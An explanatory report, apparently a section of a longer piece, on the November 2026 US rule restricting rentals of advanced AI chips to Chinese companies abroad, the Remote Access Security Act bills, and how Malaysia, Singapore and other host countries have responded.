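The restriction on transfers within the five countries makes it harder for operators to leave the business. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says that operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An operator in Malaysia now needs a licence to sell its servers to another Malaysian company, but not to sell them to the local subsidiary of an American company, so American companies may be able to buy at a discount.

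In the rule, Commerce warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports from them, imposing new licence requirements or lowering their status in the US export control system. It may also put the companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them.

### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a factory in Taiwan make them. Since 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required factories to presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips under the 3A090 controls, even if the designer describes them as something else. The presumption also applies to companies that package and test chips after manufacture. In an April 2026 rule, BIS summarised three ways to overcome the presumption, which depended on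 whether it had approved the designer, approved the packaging company or authorised the designer under certain criteria.

The November rule narrows these options for designers in places where AI chips require a licence, and for designers with parent companies there. A Singapore start-up that BIS has not approved may find it harder to have an advanced chip made, even if the chip is for a phone. BIS wants to stop companies from having a factory make chips that they could not get from Nvidia. This has little to do with renting, but it follows from the choice of the five countries.

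BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce it. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several standing permissions and the control on model weights. A Polish company with no Chinese owner can now legally buy H100s without a licence. Before November, it could do so only because BIS had chosen not to enforce the rule. The worldwide requirement had replaced an older one that covered several dozen countries. BIS restored the older one so that exports to those countries would still need a licence.

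The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a tenant to get a licence before copying the weights of certain advanced models home from Johor to Shenzhen. The new rule restricts the supply of chips but not the export of trained models, so a tenant that finishes training in time can take the weights away.

BIS kept two parts of the older system, and Morrison Foerster considers this an important feature of the repeal. One is a standing permission that helps companies manufacture advanced chips abroad. The other is the worldwide scope of the rule that subjects a foreign-made chip to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology. Without that worldwide scope, the control on rentals would be much weaker, because an operator in Japan could import Nvidia's chips from Taiwan without US law applying.

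### The dates

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Date on BIS's press release |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule appears in the Federal Register and takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete certain shipments already on their way on 19 November |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must have a licence |

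New shipments to Malaysia, or to any data centre above the threshold, needed a licence from 19 November. Only existing services have 90 days. Some press reports confused the end of that period with the start of the rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for example, said the rule "takes effect in 90 days".

The December date comes from AIAIAI.FYI. BIS allowed 30 days for qualifying shipments, and the thirtieth day is a Saturday. The allowance depends on where the goods were and does not cover servers that a customer had only ordered. This may be why Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not deliver.

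Companies began delaying or cancelling AI cloud business well before the February deadline. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of such business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. BIS appears not to have amended the rule or issued formal guidance on it in its first two weeks, and no court challenge is known. BIS can still change the rule after reading the comments but does not have to. As an interim final rule, it stays in force in the meantime.

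### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule sets terms for future rentals. Morrison Foerster report that BIS also uses it to make assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave remote access to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. They call these assertions "significant but contestable" and warn operators and suppliers to reassess their risk of enforcement.

Wiley Rein's briefing gives the conventional view that US export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026. That view is based on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

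The introduction to the rule could support a stricter reading of the earlier licence requirement. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a licence was already necessary to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" entities with Chinese headquarters or parents. The Bureau's May 2026 guidance had said the same requirement applied to exports "to" such entities. The difference may be only loose drafting. But Aivres sent its racks *to* Indosat, an Indonesian company, arguably *for* INF Tech, which had already signed a contract to use them. If the earlier requirement covered exports "for" such entities as well as "to" them, that sale needed a licence.

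BIS could also argue that a tenant who reserves thousands of chips for three years has become the chips' end user, which would make the rental itself an unlicensed in-country transfer.

A company facing a penalty would have good defences. BIS itself describes the control as "new", and it would have been largely unnecessary if large rentals to Chinese companies had already needed a licence. BIS had also never published a threshold, so an operator in 2024 could not have known whether a rental of 100 chips, or 1,000, or one that lasted a week, would make its tenant an end user. US courts expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before it punishes anyone, and BIS's published opinions had suggested that such rentals were not forbidden.

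The dispute affects current dealings as well as fines for past ones, because the EAR also forbid anyone to finance, service, sell or use an item that they know was supplied unlawfully. If the Jakarta racks had needed a licence that nobody obtained, a bank that refinanced them or an engineer who repaired them could be breaking the law today. Hogan Lovells read BIS's concession of May 2026 as letting data centres keep using chips that had lacked a required licence. But the concession dealt with the headquarters requirement, and a lender would take a risk by assuming that it also protected every past rental.

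The risk varies from deal to deal. An American cloud company that rented a few shared servers to a Chinese start-up by the hour did almost exactly what BIS approved in 2009. A supplier faces more risk if it found the Chinese tenant before selling an operator the racks to serve that tenant, because BIS could argue that the supplier knew at the time of the sale whom the chips were for.

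## Which routes does the rule leave open, and what would the Remote Access Security Act add?

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can punish a company that delivers a chip, or changes what a chip is for, without the required licence. Its power over a company that only continues to rent out chips it already has is much less clear, because BIS has long treated computing power as a service outside its regulations. A Chinese company can therefore still look for computing power that it can use without anyone moving a controlled chip or changing what the chip is for. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over the rental itself.

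### Chips that are already in place

If INF Tech still rents Indosat's 32 racks in Jakarta, Indosat must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving it. If Indosat continues without one, BIS may be unable to show that Indosat broke the law, but could deny it more chips or put it on the Entity List.

A national telecoms company has a lot to lose from that. A company set up to own a single cluster has less to lose, because it may never need another large delivery and its investors can form a new company for their next project. It would still need replacements for chips that fail, and its bank might object.

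BIS has a stronger case when an operator began serving Chinese customers only after the rule took effect. For example, a company in Osaka might have rented 2,000 H100s to Japanese firms for two years, then switched them all to a Chinese customer in January 2027. BIS treats the switch as an in-country transfer, because the rule makes computing for such customers, above the threshold, a separate end use. The operator could reply that it is still using the chips to sell computing power, as it did before January, and that BIS itself says the tenant receives no item. BIS probably has the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts BIS from most of the statute under which companies usually challenge regulations, so an operator might not be able to make its case until BIS tried to penalise it.

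An operator that has served Chinese companies all along therefore faces a milder threat than a newcomer with the same chips and the same tenant. It is unclear how BIS would treat a data centre above the threshold that replaces one Chinese tenant with another that uses the same amount of computing. The data centre would provide no more computing to Chinese companies in total, but it would have ended one service and begun a new one.

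### Data centres in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new control does not cover data centres in the United States, although the Bureau describes it as applying to data centres "wherever located". The control requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. A server moved from California to Virginia stays in the country, one brought from Taiwan is an import, and an in-country transfer by definition takes place in a foreign country. An American cloud company could therefore serve ByteDance with 80,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, even if its suppliers would need one before it could serve ByteDance with 800 in Johor.

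Chinese companies do rent chips in American data centres. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that data centres in the United States supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounts for most of that share. The center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

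At the $3.10 or so per chip-hour that Datasection's Osaka contract implies, 60,000 chips would cost

60,000 × 8,760 × $3.10 ≈ $1.6 billion

a year, and 200,000 would cost about $5.4 billion. Rogelberg also cites SemiAnalysis for a much larger sum, tens of billions of dollars of Chinese investment in the use of US data centres by the end of 2026. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the larger one includes commitments for later years, or buildings as well as chips.

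Some of the rented chips may serve TikTok's US business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than Chinese AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute that Rogelberg cites, suggests that the share is so small because Chinese companies probably prefer other countries, since the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the US. The November rule may change that preference because it makes large clusters abroad harder to get but doesn't affect those in the US.

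Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied that it was a loophole. His description is fair for rentals inside the United States, because successive administrations knew about them and chose not to require a licence. The government still has some control over these rentals because it limits what US persons may do for foreign weapons programmes. The customer checks that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have applied to American cloud companies, but Commerce never completed them.

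### Staying below the threshold

A data centre can provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s, or any other chips with the same total processing performance (TPP), without passing the threshold of 12 million. To judge how much that allows, compare it with a model that mattered. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest models with published weights, had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. On 757 chips of that class the training would take

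2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours,

or about 153 days. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and needed less than two months. Its figure covers only the final training, without the research and trial runs that came before, so a tenant that started from nothing would need more than five months.

The largest training runs are far beyond the reach of such a tenant. Meta reported in July 2024 that training its Llama 3.1 405B model took about 30.8 million H100-hours, eleven times DeepSeek's figure. The same run would take 757 chips more than four and a half years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released a year later, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. At a realistic 10²⁵ operations a year together, 757 chips would need half a century. Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, but the amount of computation used in training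 has been rising.

The threshold keeps a tenant at one site from training the largest models, but it allows much other work, such as adapting an existing model, testing new training methods on small models, or serving a modest number of users. It also permits more over time, because better methods let developers train an equally good model with less computing.

A customer can get more chips by renting from several operators. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators in Japan has 7,000 in all, and on Morrison Foerster's reading of the rule, none of the ten has passed the threshold. Ten separate clusters are nearly as good as one for answering users' requests or running many small experiments, since each request or experiment needs only a few chips.

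A single large training run is harder to divide, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. The tenant would have to connect the sites itself over long-distance lines and adapt its software to the slower exchange. Connecting the sites might turn them into linked data centres, even if the ten operators did not know of each other. But a supplier needs a licence only if it knows the computing will exceed the threshold, and the supplier of one site may have no way of knowing about the other nine.

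In the five countries where new chips for most operators now need a licence, an operator can still rent out the chips it already has, as long as computing for Chinese customers stays below the threshold.

### Customers whose ownership is unclear

The rule still applies when a Chinese company rents through a reseller or a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. But the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a chain of companies makes it harder for the supplier to know who is ultimately renting the chips.

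Some customers would be difficult to classify even if the operator knew everything about them. For example, a start-up with an office in Singapore might have no parent company and belong directly to its founder, a Chinese citizen who lives in Hangzhou. Operators must look for ownership or control by people in D:5 countries, so a careful one would find the founder, but it might still conclude that it needed no licence. BIS could answer that the start-up's real headquarters is in Hangzhou if the founder runs it from there. A company owned by several Chinese investors, none of whom controls it, poses much the same problem.

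### Chips that BIS does not control

The threshold counts only advanced computing items, so a data centre in Osaka could rent a Chinese company any number of chips that score below BIS's performance limits. Chinese companies have little reason to rent them, because they can get comparable chips at home.

US controls can cover chips designed by foreign companies. Nearly all factories that make advanced chips use American machines or software, and BIS kept the worldwide scope of its rule on products made with US technology. A powerful European or South Korean chip made in Taiwan would normally face the same licence requirement as Nvidia's.

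Chips made in China are the most likely exception, since their makers have no reason to apply to BIS for a licence. But BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been produced in breach of US export controls, and that anyone who used them without authorisation risked breaking the law too. An operator that buys no American goods may ignore that warning, but doing so is too risky for one that also wants Nvidia's chips. The Chinese chips' weaker performance limits this route more than the law does. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's report, told Rogelberg that American hardware is "still the best thing they can get their hands on".

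### Paying for answers

A Chinese company that wants only a model's answers can pay the model's developer for them instead of renting chips.

Whether the rule covers this depends on what it means to provide computing power "to or for" a company. In the ordinary sense, the developer uses its computing power to produce a service, as an online shop does, and the customer buys the service. BIS drew a similar distinction in January 2025, when its conditions for approved data centres listed access to models separately from raw computing power. But "for" can be read broadly, and BIS says it wants to control the running of advanced models as well as their training. The argument that a licence is needed is stronger if the developer reserves machines for one Chinese customer, or trains a special version of the model on that customer's data. No licence is needed in any of these cases if the data centre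 is in the United States.

A model's answers can only partly replace chips. They are enough for a company that wants to add a chatbot to its website. An AI developer can use a stronger model's answers as training data, a technique called distillation, but still needs chips of its own for the training.

The US government has tried to restrict access to particular models by other means. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary to the American developer Anthropic. The letter required a licence to export, reexport or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. It relied on the controls on military intelligence and defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country. Customers who query a model over the internet do not receive the model, so it was doubtful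 whether the letter covered that use. Anthropic shut off access anyway. It has since made a newer version, Fable 5.2, generally available.

### What the House bill would change

RASA would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House version, H.R. 2683, defines remote access as a foreign person using an item subject to the EAR over a network from a different location. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the definition covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce has determined could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy interests. According to Freshfields, a company would be liable only if it knew that someone was using the item remotely or negligently failed to find out.

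According to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, BIS could then license remote access and penalise anyone who gave or obtained it without a licence. Under ECRA, a wilful offender can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million, and BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If BIS counted Datasection's whole $406 million contract as the transaction, the limit would be $812 million. Baker McKenzie expects that BIS could pursue foreign companies as well as American ones.

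The bill would make it easier for BIS to control the use of chips already in place. Each day's use of Indosat's racks by engineers in Shanghai would count as remote access, so BIS would no longer have to find a delivery or a change of use. It could order the service to stop instead of relying on the threat of refusing later shipments.

The Act would also cover data centres in the United States, because goods there are subject to the EAR even if nobody exports them, and the House definition does not require the chip to be abroad. The definition does require a foreign person to be involved. If ByteDance's American subsidiary rented chips in Virginia, use by its staff in California would not meet that requirement, but use by engineers logging in from Beijing would.

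RASA does not itself restrict anything. BIS would have to decide which items, countries and uses to control, and could set a threshold above or below 12 million TPP, or set none. Supporters present this as an advantage. In a February letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and three co-signatories from other organisations wrote that the bill extends existing authority and imposes no new controls. They cited Tencent's use of Datasection's chips, and a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over human rights, had used restricted Nvidia chips through cloud companies.

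The letter argued that BIS needed the bill to act. Nine months later BIS restricted large rentals abroad without the bill, so the argument for passing it now depends more on smaller rentals, on chips in the United States and on how well the rule would survive a challenge. The bill also complicates BIS's claims about the past, because a company under investigation for a 2024 rental could cite the 369 House votes to give BIS this power as evidence that BIS didn't already have it.

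### The narrower Senate bill

Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. It differs from the House bill in what it covers, who the customer is and what kind of service the customer buys.

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items that the EAR list by technical description, such as advanced chips |
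| Customers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Services | Any access over a network | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |

According to IAPS's summary, the Senate text covers companies that are located or headquartered in one of those places, or subject to their jurisdiction. The summary does not mention ultimate parents. The engineers with the suitcases worked for a Chinese company that rented through a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, and a lawyer might argue that the subsidiary was a Malaysian company under Malaysian jurisdiction. BIS would presumably reply that the engineers in Beijing were the ones using the chips. The November rule avoids this problem because it explicitly mentions the ultimate parent.

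IAPS's main criticism concerns the kind of service. The Senate bill takes its definition from the US standards agency NIST, which distinguishes three levels of cloud computing. In the most basic, IaaS, the customer rents bare machines. In platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the machines and basic software, and the customer supplies a program or data to run on them. In software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as email in a web browser.

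A company can train a model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. It uploads its data and training program, the provider's software spreads the work over the chips, and the company downloads the weights. The Senate bill would let BIS regulate the rental of bare machines but probably not the managed service, even if both used the same 2,000 chips. An operator with Chinese tenants would therefore have a reason to add software and call its product a platform. IAPS wants the definition to include platform as a service (PaaS) and any managed service for developing, training or operating AI models, but would keep the Senate's narrower list of items.

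### The fear that the bill is too broad

The House version is open to the opposite criticism, that it covers too much. Almost every American product is subject to the EAR, including ordinary software that a company can sell to most of the world without a licence. A customer in France who opens an American accounting program in a web browser is a foreign person using such an item over a network. Baker McKenzie thinks the law would probably not affect every online service, because the Secretary would have to find a serious risk. But that decision would be up to the Secretary, and a later Secretary could decide differently.

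The change would be considerable for cloud companies even if BIS used the power sparingly. Wise writes that these companies have based their compliance work for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export, and that the bill could significantly disrupt that work. A company that now checks who receives its goods would have to check who logs in and from where. IAPS, which supports the bill, warns that too broad a version would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services.

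The choice of whether to cover SaaS matters most for access to AI models. The House definition appears to cover SaaS, including the sale of a finished model's answers, so BIS could decide which foreigners may use an American chatbot. IAPS does not see this as a reason to exclude SaaS. It argues that Congress could set clear limits on this power, so that officials would rely less on controls poorly suited to AI models, such as those in the letter to Anthropic.

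### Where the bill stands

The House passed RASA on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and by the end of July the Senate had not voted on this one. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. Freshfields thought it could also pass as part of the annual defence bill.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long and includes three new measures on chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). When lawmakers first moved to add three such measures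 in July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) named the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them, though negotiators could have put a provision on remote access elsewhere in the text.

As of 9 December, neither version of RASA had become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and the House would have to vote again.

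In the table, "yes" under the two bills means that BIS could regulate the route if it chose to.

| Route | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre abroad that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence needed | Yes | Yes, for IaaS |
| Chips already abroad, switched to Chinese companies after 19 November | Licence needed if it takes the data centre over the threshold | Yes | Yes, for IaaS |
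| Chips already abroad, serving Chinese companies above the threshold since before the rule | Licence needed by 17 February 2027, on pain of export restrictions | Yes | Yes, for IaaS |
| Data centre in the United States | Not covered | Yes, if a foreign person uses the chips | Yes, for IaaS |
| Computing below the threshold | Not covered, apart from new chips for the five countries | Yes | Yes, for IaaS |
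| Foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company | Covered, if the supplier knows | Yes | Unclear |
| Singapore company that a Chinese citizen owns directly | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Managed service for training a model | Probably covered above the threshold | Yes | Probably not |
| Answers from a finished model | Unclear abroad, not covered in the United States | Apparently yes | No |
| Chips not subject to the EAR | Not covered | No | No |

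## What have the countries that host the data centres done?

Host governments have mostly acted against smuggling and left rentals alone. Lawful rentals bring them investment and construction work, and they don't share the security concern behind the US controls. But smuggling can make a host country lose its own supply of American chips. Malaysia therefore controls chips that leave the country, and Singapore prosecutes people who lie to suppliers about where chips are going. Neither appears to treat remote use of a chip as an export.

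### What a host gains and risks

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa reports that 86 data-centre and cloud-computing projects made up 35.2 per cent of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. These are approvals, so companies have yet to spend much of the money. The government can tax the companies that come, though it has also used tax incentives to attract them.

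The main local drawback is the demand for electricity. In early November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. Peninsular Malaysia's record demand in 2024 was about 20,000 megawatts. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, and many of them cannot be running yet. Singapore, which has little land or power to spare, has just over 1,600 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

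Malaysia also has to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. Across all industries, American companies accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the investment approved in those nine months, and Chinese companies for about 38 billion. If the government turned Chinese tenants away, it would offend its joint second-largest foreign investor. If it let chips leak to China, Washington could cut off the hardware that every data centre in the country needs, including those that serve Malaysian banks and hospitals.

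### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

In March 2025 the trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to watch every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. On 14 July 2025 his ministry announced that anyone who exports, transships or sends in transit high-performance AI chips of US origin needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law. (Goods in transit pass through a country on the way to another. In a transshipment, a port moves them from one ship or aircraft to another.)

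AI chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic items that always need a permit, so the ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Act. The provision requires exporters to give at least 30 days' notice before an unlisted item leaves if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse it. The ministry said this would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

The permit affects the Johor server from the first section only if the server crosses the border. The table compares the permit with US law as of 2025.

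| What the Malaysian owner does with the server | Malaysian permit | US licence in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports it and installs it in Johor | Not needed | Not needed |
| Rents it to a company in Shenzhen | Not needed | Not needed for commercial work |
| Sells it to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Johor | Not needed | Needed, because of the Chinese parent |
| Ships it to Shenzhen | Needed | Needed |

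If the owner sold the server to the Chinese subsidiary, the server would never leave Johor, so Malaysian customs officers would have nothing to inspect. The permit does not affect rentals either. The Strategic Trade Act counts sending controlled technology abroad electronically as an export, but a tenant that only runs its own program receives no such technology.

In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia also promised to align with US export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them. The agreement does not by itself bind data centre operators in Johor.

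### Malaysia's answer to the November rule

Johari first responded on 18 November by saying that operators should comply with the new US restrictions. Speaking in Shenzhen, he also said that Malaysia wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to data-centre services for third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. The second question covers chip rentals. His ministry planned to notify all 117 projects once Washington had officially told Malaysia its requirements. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for more guidance and support for the companies that would have to apply for licences.

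The ministry was already looking for smuggled chips. On 13 November, it said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether they had done it lawfully (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Malaysia went further after BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The ministry told the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the agency that promotes and approves investment, to notify data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysia has thus asked its operators to refuse services that the Entity List may still allow. The request could matter in practice because Speedmatrix, one of the seven, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian company YTL, according to a New York Times report relayed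 by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

Tan calls the measure an advisory, and it is unclear what penalty, if any, an operator would face for ignoring it. It also covers only seven Chinese companies, so Malaysia still lets an operator in Johor rent chips to any other.

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition requiring American companies that produce chips in Malaysia to export them only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia would not agree to any condition that stops companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and producing chips for their own markets. Anwar said he had put this position to President Trump in Manila, and compared the export condition to a Saudi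 investor wanting oil produced in Malaysia sent to Saudi Arabia for processing.

Despite the headline, neither condition matches the November rule, which applies to chips shipped to Malaysia for data centres. The rule does not require American companies to send Malaysian-made chips only to the United States, or forbid Chinese companies to build factories. Anwar may have been describing separate trade talks, since he referred to "existing agreements" and to factories that make chips for export. He said that the government had concerns about the restrictions, but did not say whether it objected to the licence requirement for Malaysian operators or to the limit on Chinese tenants.

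### How Singapore prosecutes without enforcing US law

Singapore says it enforces its own law and multilateral export controls, but not another country's unilateral ones. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying in Canberra on 24 November, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them.

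Singapore's prosecutors can still act when a buyer lies. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers from Dell and Supermicro that probably contained Nvidia chips. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that investigators did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Because the alleged crime was deceiving the suppliers, the prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had broken a US export rule. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that the police and customs took a similar approach to Megaspeed, investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.

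Fraud law works against smugglers because they usually have to deceive somebody to get the chips. It does not apply to an operator that truthfully tells its supplier it will keep the servers in Singapore and rent them to a company in Shanghai.

Singapore's government has offered to let American officials inspect data centres themselves. US inspectors have no authority on foreign soil, so they need the host's consent to enter a building and count servers. BIS made such a visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the two governments are now working on a regular mechanism for inspections. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore lacked full information about where chips ended up, and that when it asked the United States for information, "Not all of it was forthcoming."

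One statistic has caused a lot of suspicion. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, while only about 1 per cent of its chips were in use there. If the two percentages are comparable, then roughly

(22 − 1) ÷ 22 ≈ 95 per cent

of the chips billed to Singapore went somewhere else. That is not in itself evidence of smuggling. Many international companies buy through a Singapore office, and Tham reports Wong's explanation that the great majority of these chips never enter the country. A server that a Singapore office pays for and a Taiwanese factory sends directly to Sydney counts as a Singapore sale. But the practice does separate the company on the invoice from the place where the chips are, which makes a false destination harder to notice.

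Wong expected the November rule to have some effect on this trade and thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

### Singapore's talks with Washington and its new bill

Singapore's government wants what its digital minister, Josephine Teo, calls "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026). On 17 November Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for it. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to keep discussing investigations that involve Megaspeed and Supermicro. Neither side has said what an arrangement would contain. It could range from faster licences for known companies to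 an exemption like the one American companies have.

Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). Singapore remained one of the five countries to which exports require a BIS licence.

Singapore is also preparing to license data centres, but for different reasons. In September 2026 the government introduced a Digital Infrastructure Bill. CNA's *Proposed licensing regimes to beef up security, sustainability of Singapore's data centres* (2026) describes licensing regimes for data centres and cloud services, and quotes the digital ministry's aim of assuring users that the infrastructure is secure and resilient. Young (2026) reports in *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback* that existing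 sites would get time to meet energy-efficiency requirements. These aims are unrelated to tenants' nationality, but licensing would give regulators direct power over operators, which they could later use to ask about customers if the government decided to.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China. Ang quotes the minister as promising closer scrutiny of the companies involved, "especially data centers". Thailand's export control law, passed in 2019, targets weapons of mass destruction, so officials can do little under it to stop a commercial rental.

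Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect operations and investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had helped an American criminal investigation by raiding the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found unused server racks with no GPUs in them. Ang writes that this suggests the chips were never installed there, though they could also have been removed. Either way, the raid shows that a host country can help by inspecting sites. An American investigator could learn from Nvidia's sales records that chips had been sold for a site in Indonesia, but would need an inspection to find out that they were missing.

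Brazil is the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia. Its 1995 law on sensitive exports is unusual in covering services as well as goods, but it defines those services as supplying the technical information or assistance needed to develop, make or use a sensitive item. Renting out time on a chip does not obviously fit that definition. Brazil has one very large project with a Chinese connection, a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará that TikTok announced in December 2025, with a planned investment of more than 200 billion reais. A supplier sending chips to Ceará would need a licence because of the destination. The November rule's exception for recommender systems, such as TikTok's, would not remove that requirement, because it belongs to the control on serving Chinese companies.

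### Operators' reactions

Investors reacted within a day of the announcement. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) cites a report by The Edge Malaysia that shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor, fell by as much as 19.35 per cent during trading on 17 November. The drop reflects investors' fear more than actual damage.

Operators in Singapore were calmer. Young (2026), in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, reports that they expected limited disruption, although companies headquartered in Singapore could be at a disadvantage against American ones. Singtel, the national telecommunications company, said it would work with the government to get the licences it needed. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

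The BIS exemption for American companies helps cloud companies that own their servers much more than landlords such as Digital Realty, because it covers only companies that receive or use the chips. Digital Realty mainly offers colocation, so a Singapore bank that puts its own H100s in Digital Realty's building would presumably still need a licence.

In Johor, the property consultant Samuel Tan told Mustaffa, "Capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective". Tan said that projects which depend heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble finding money. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to fix the price, about half of it for Chinese clients, because the expected profit could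 exceed the penalty for not using the power.

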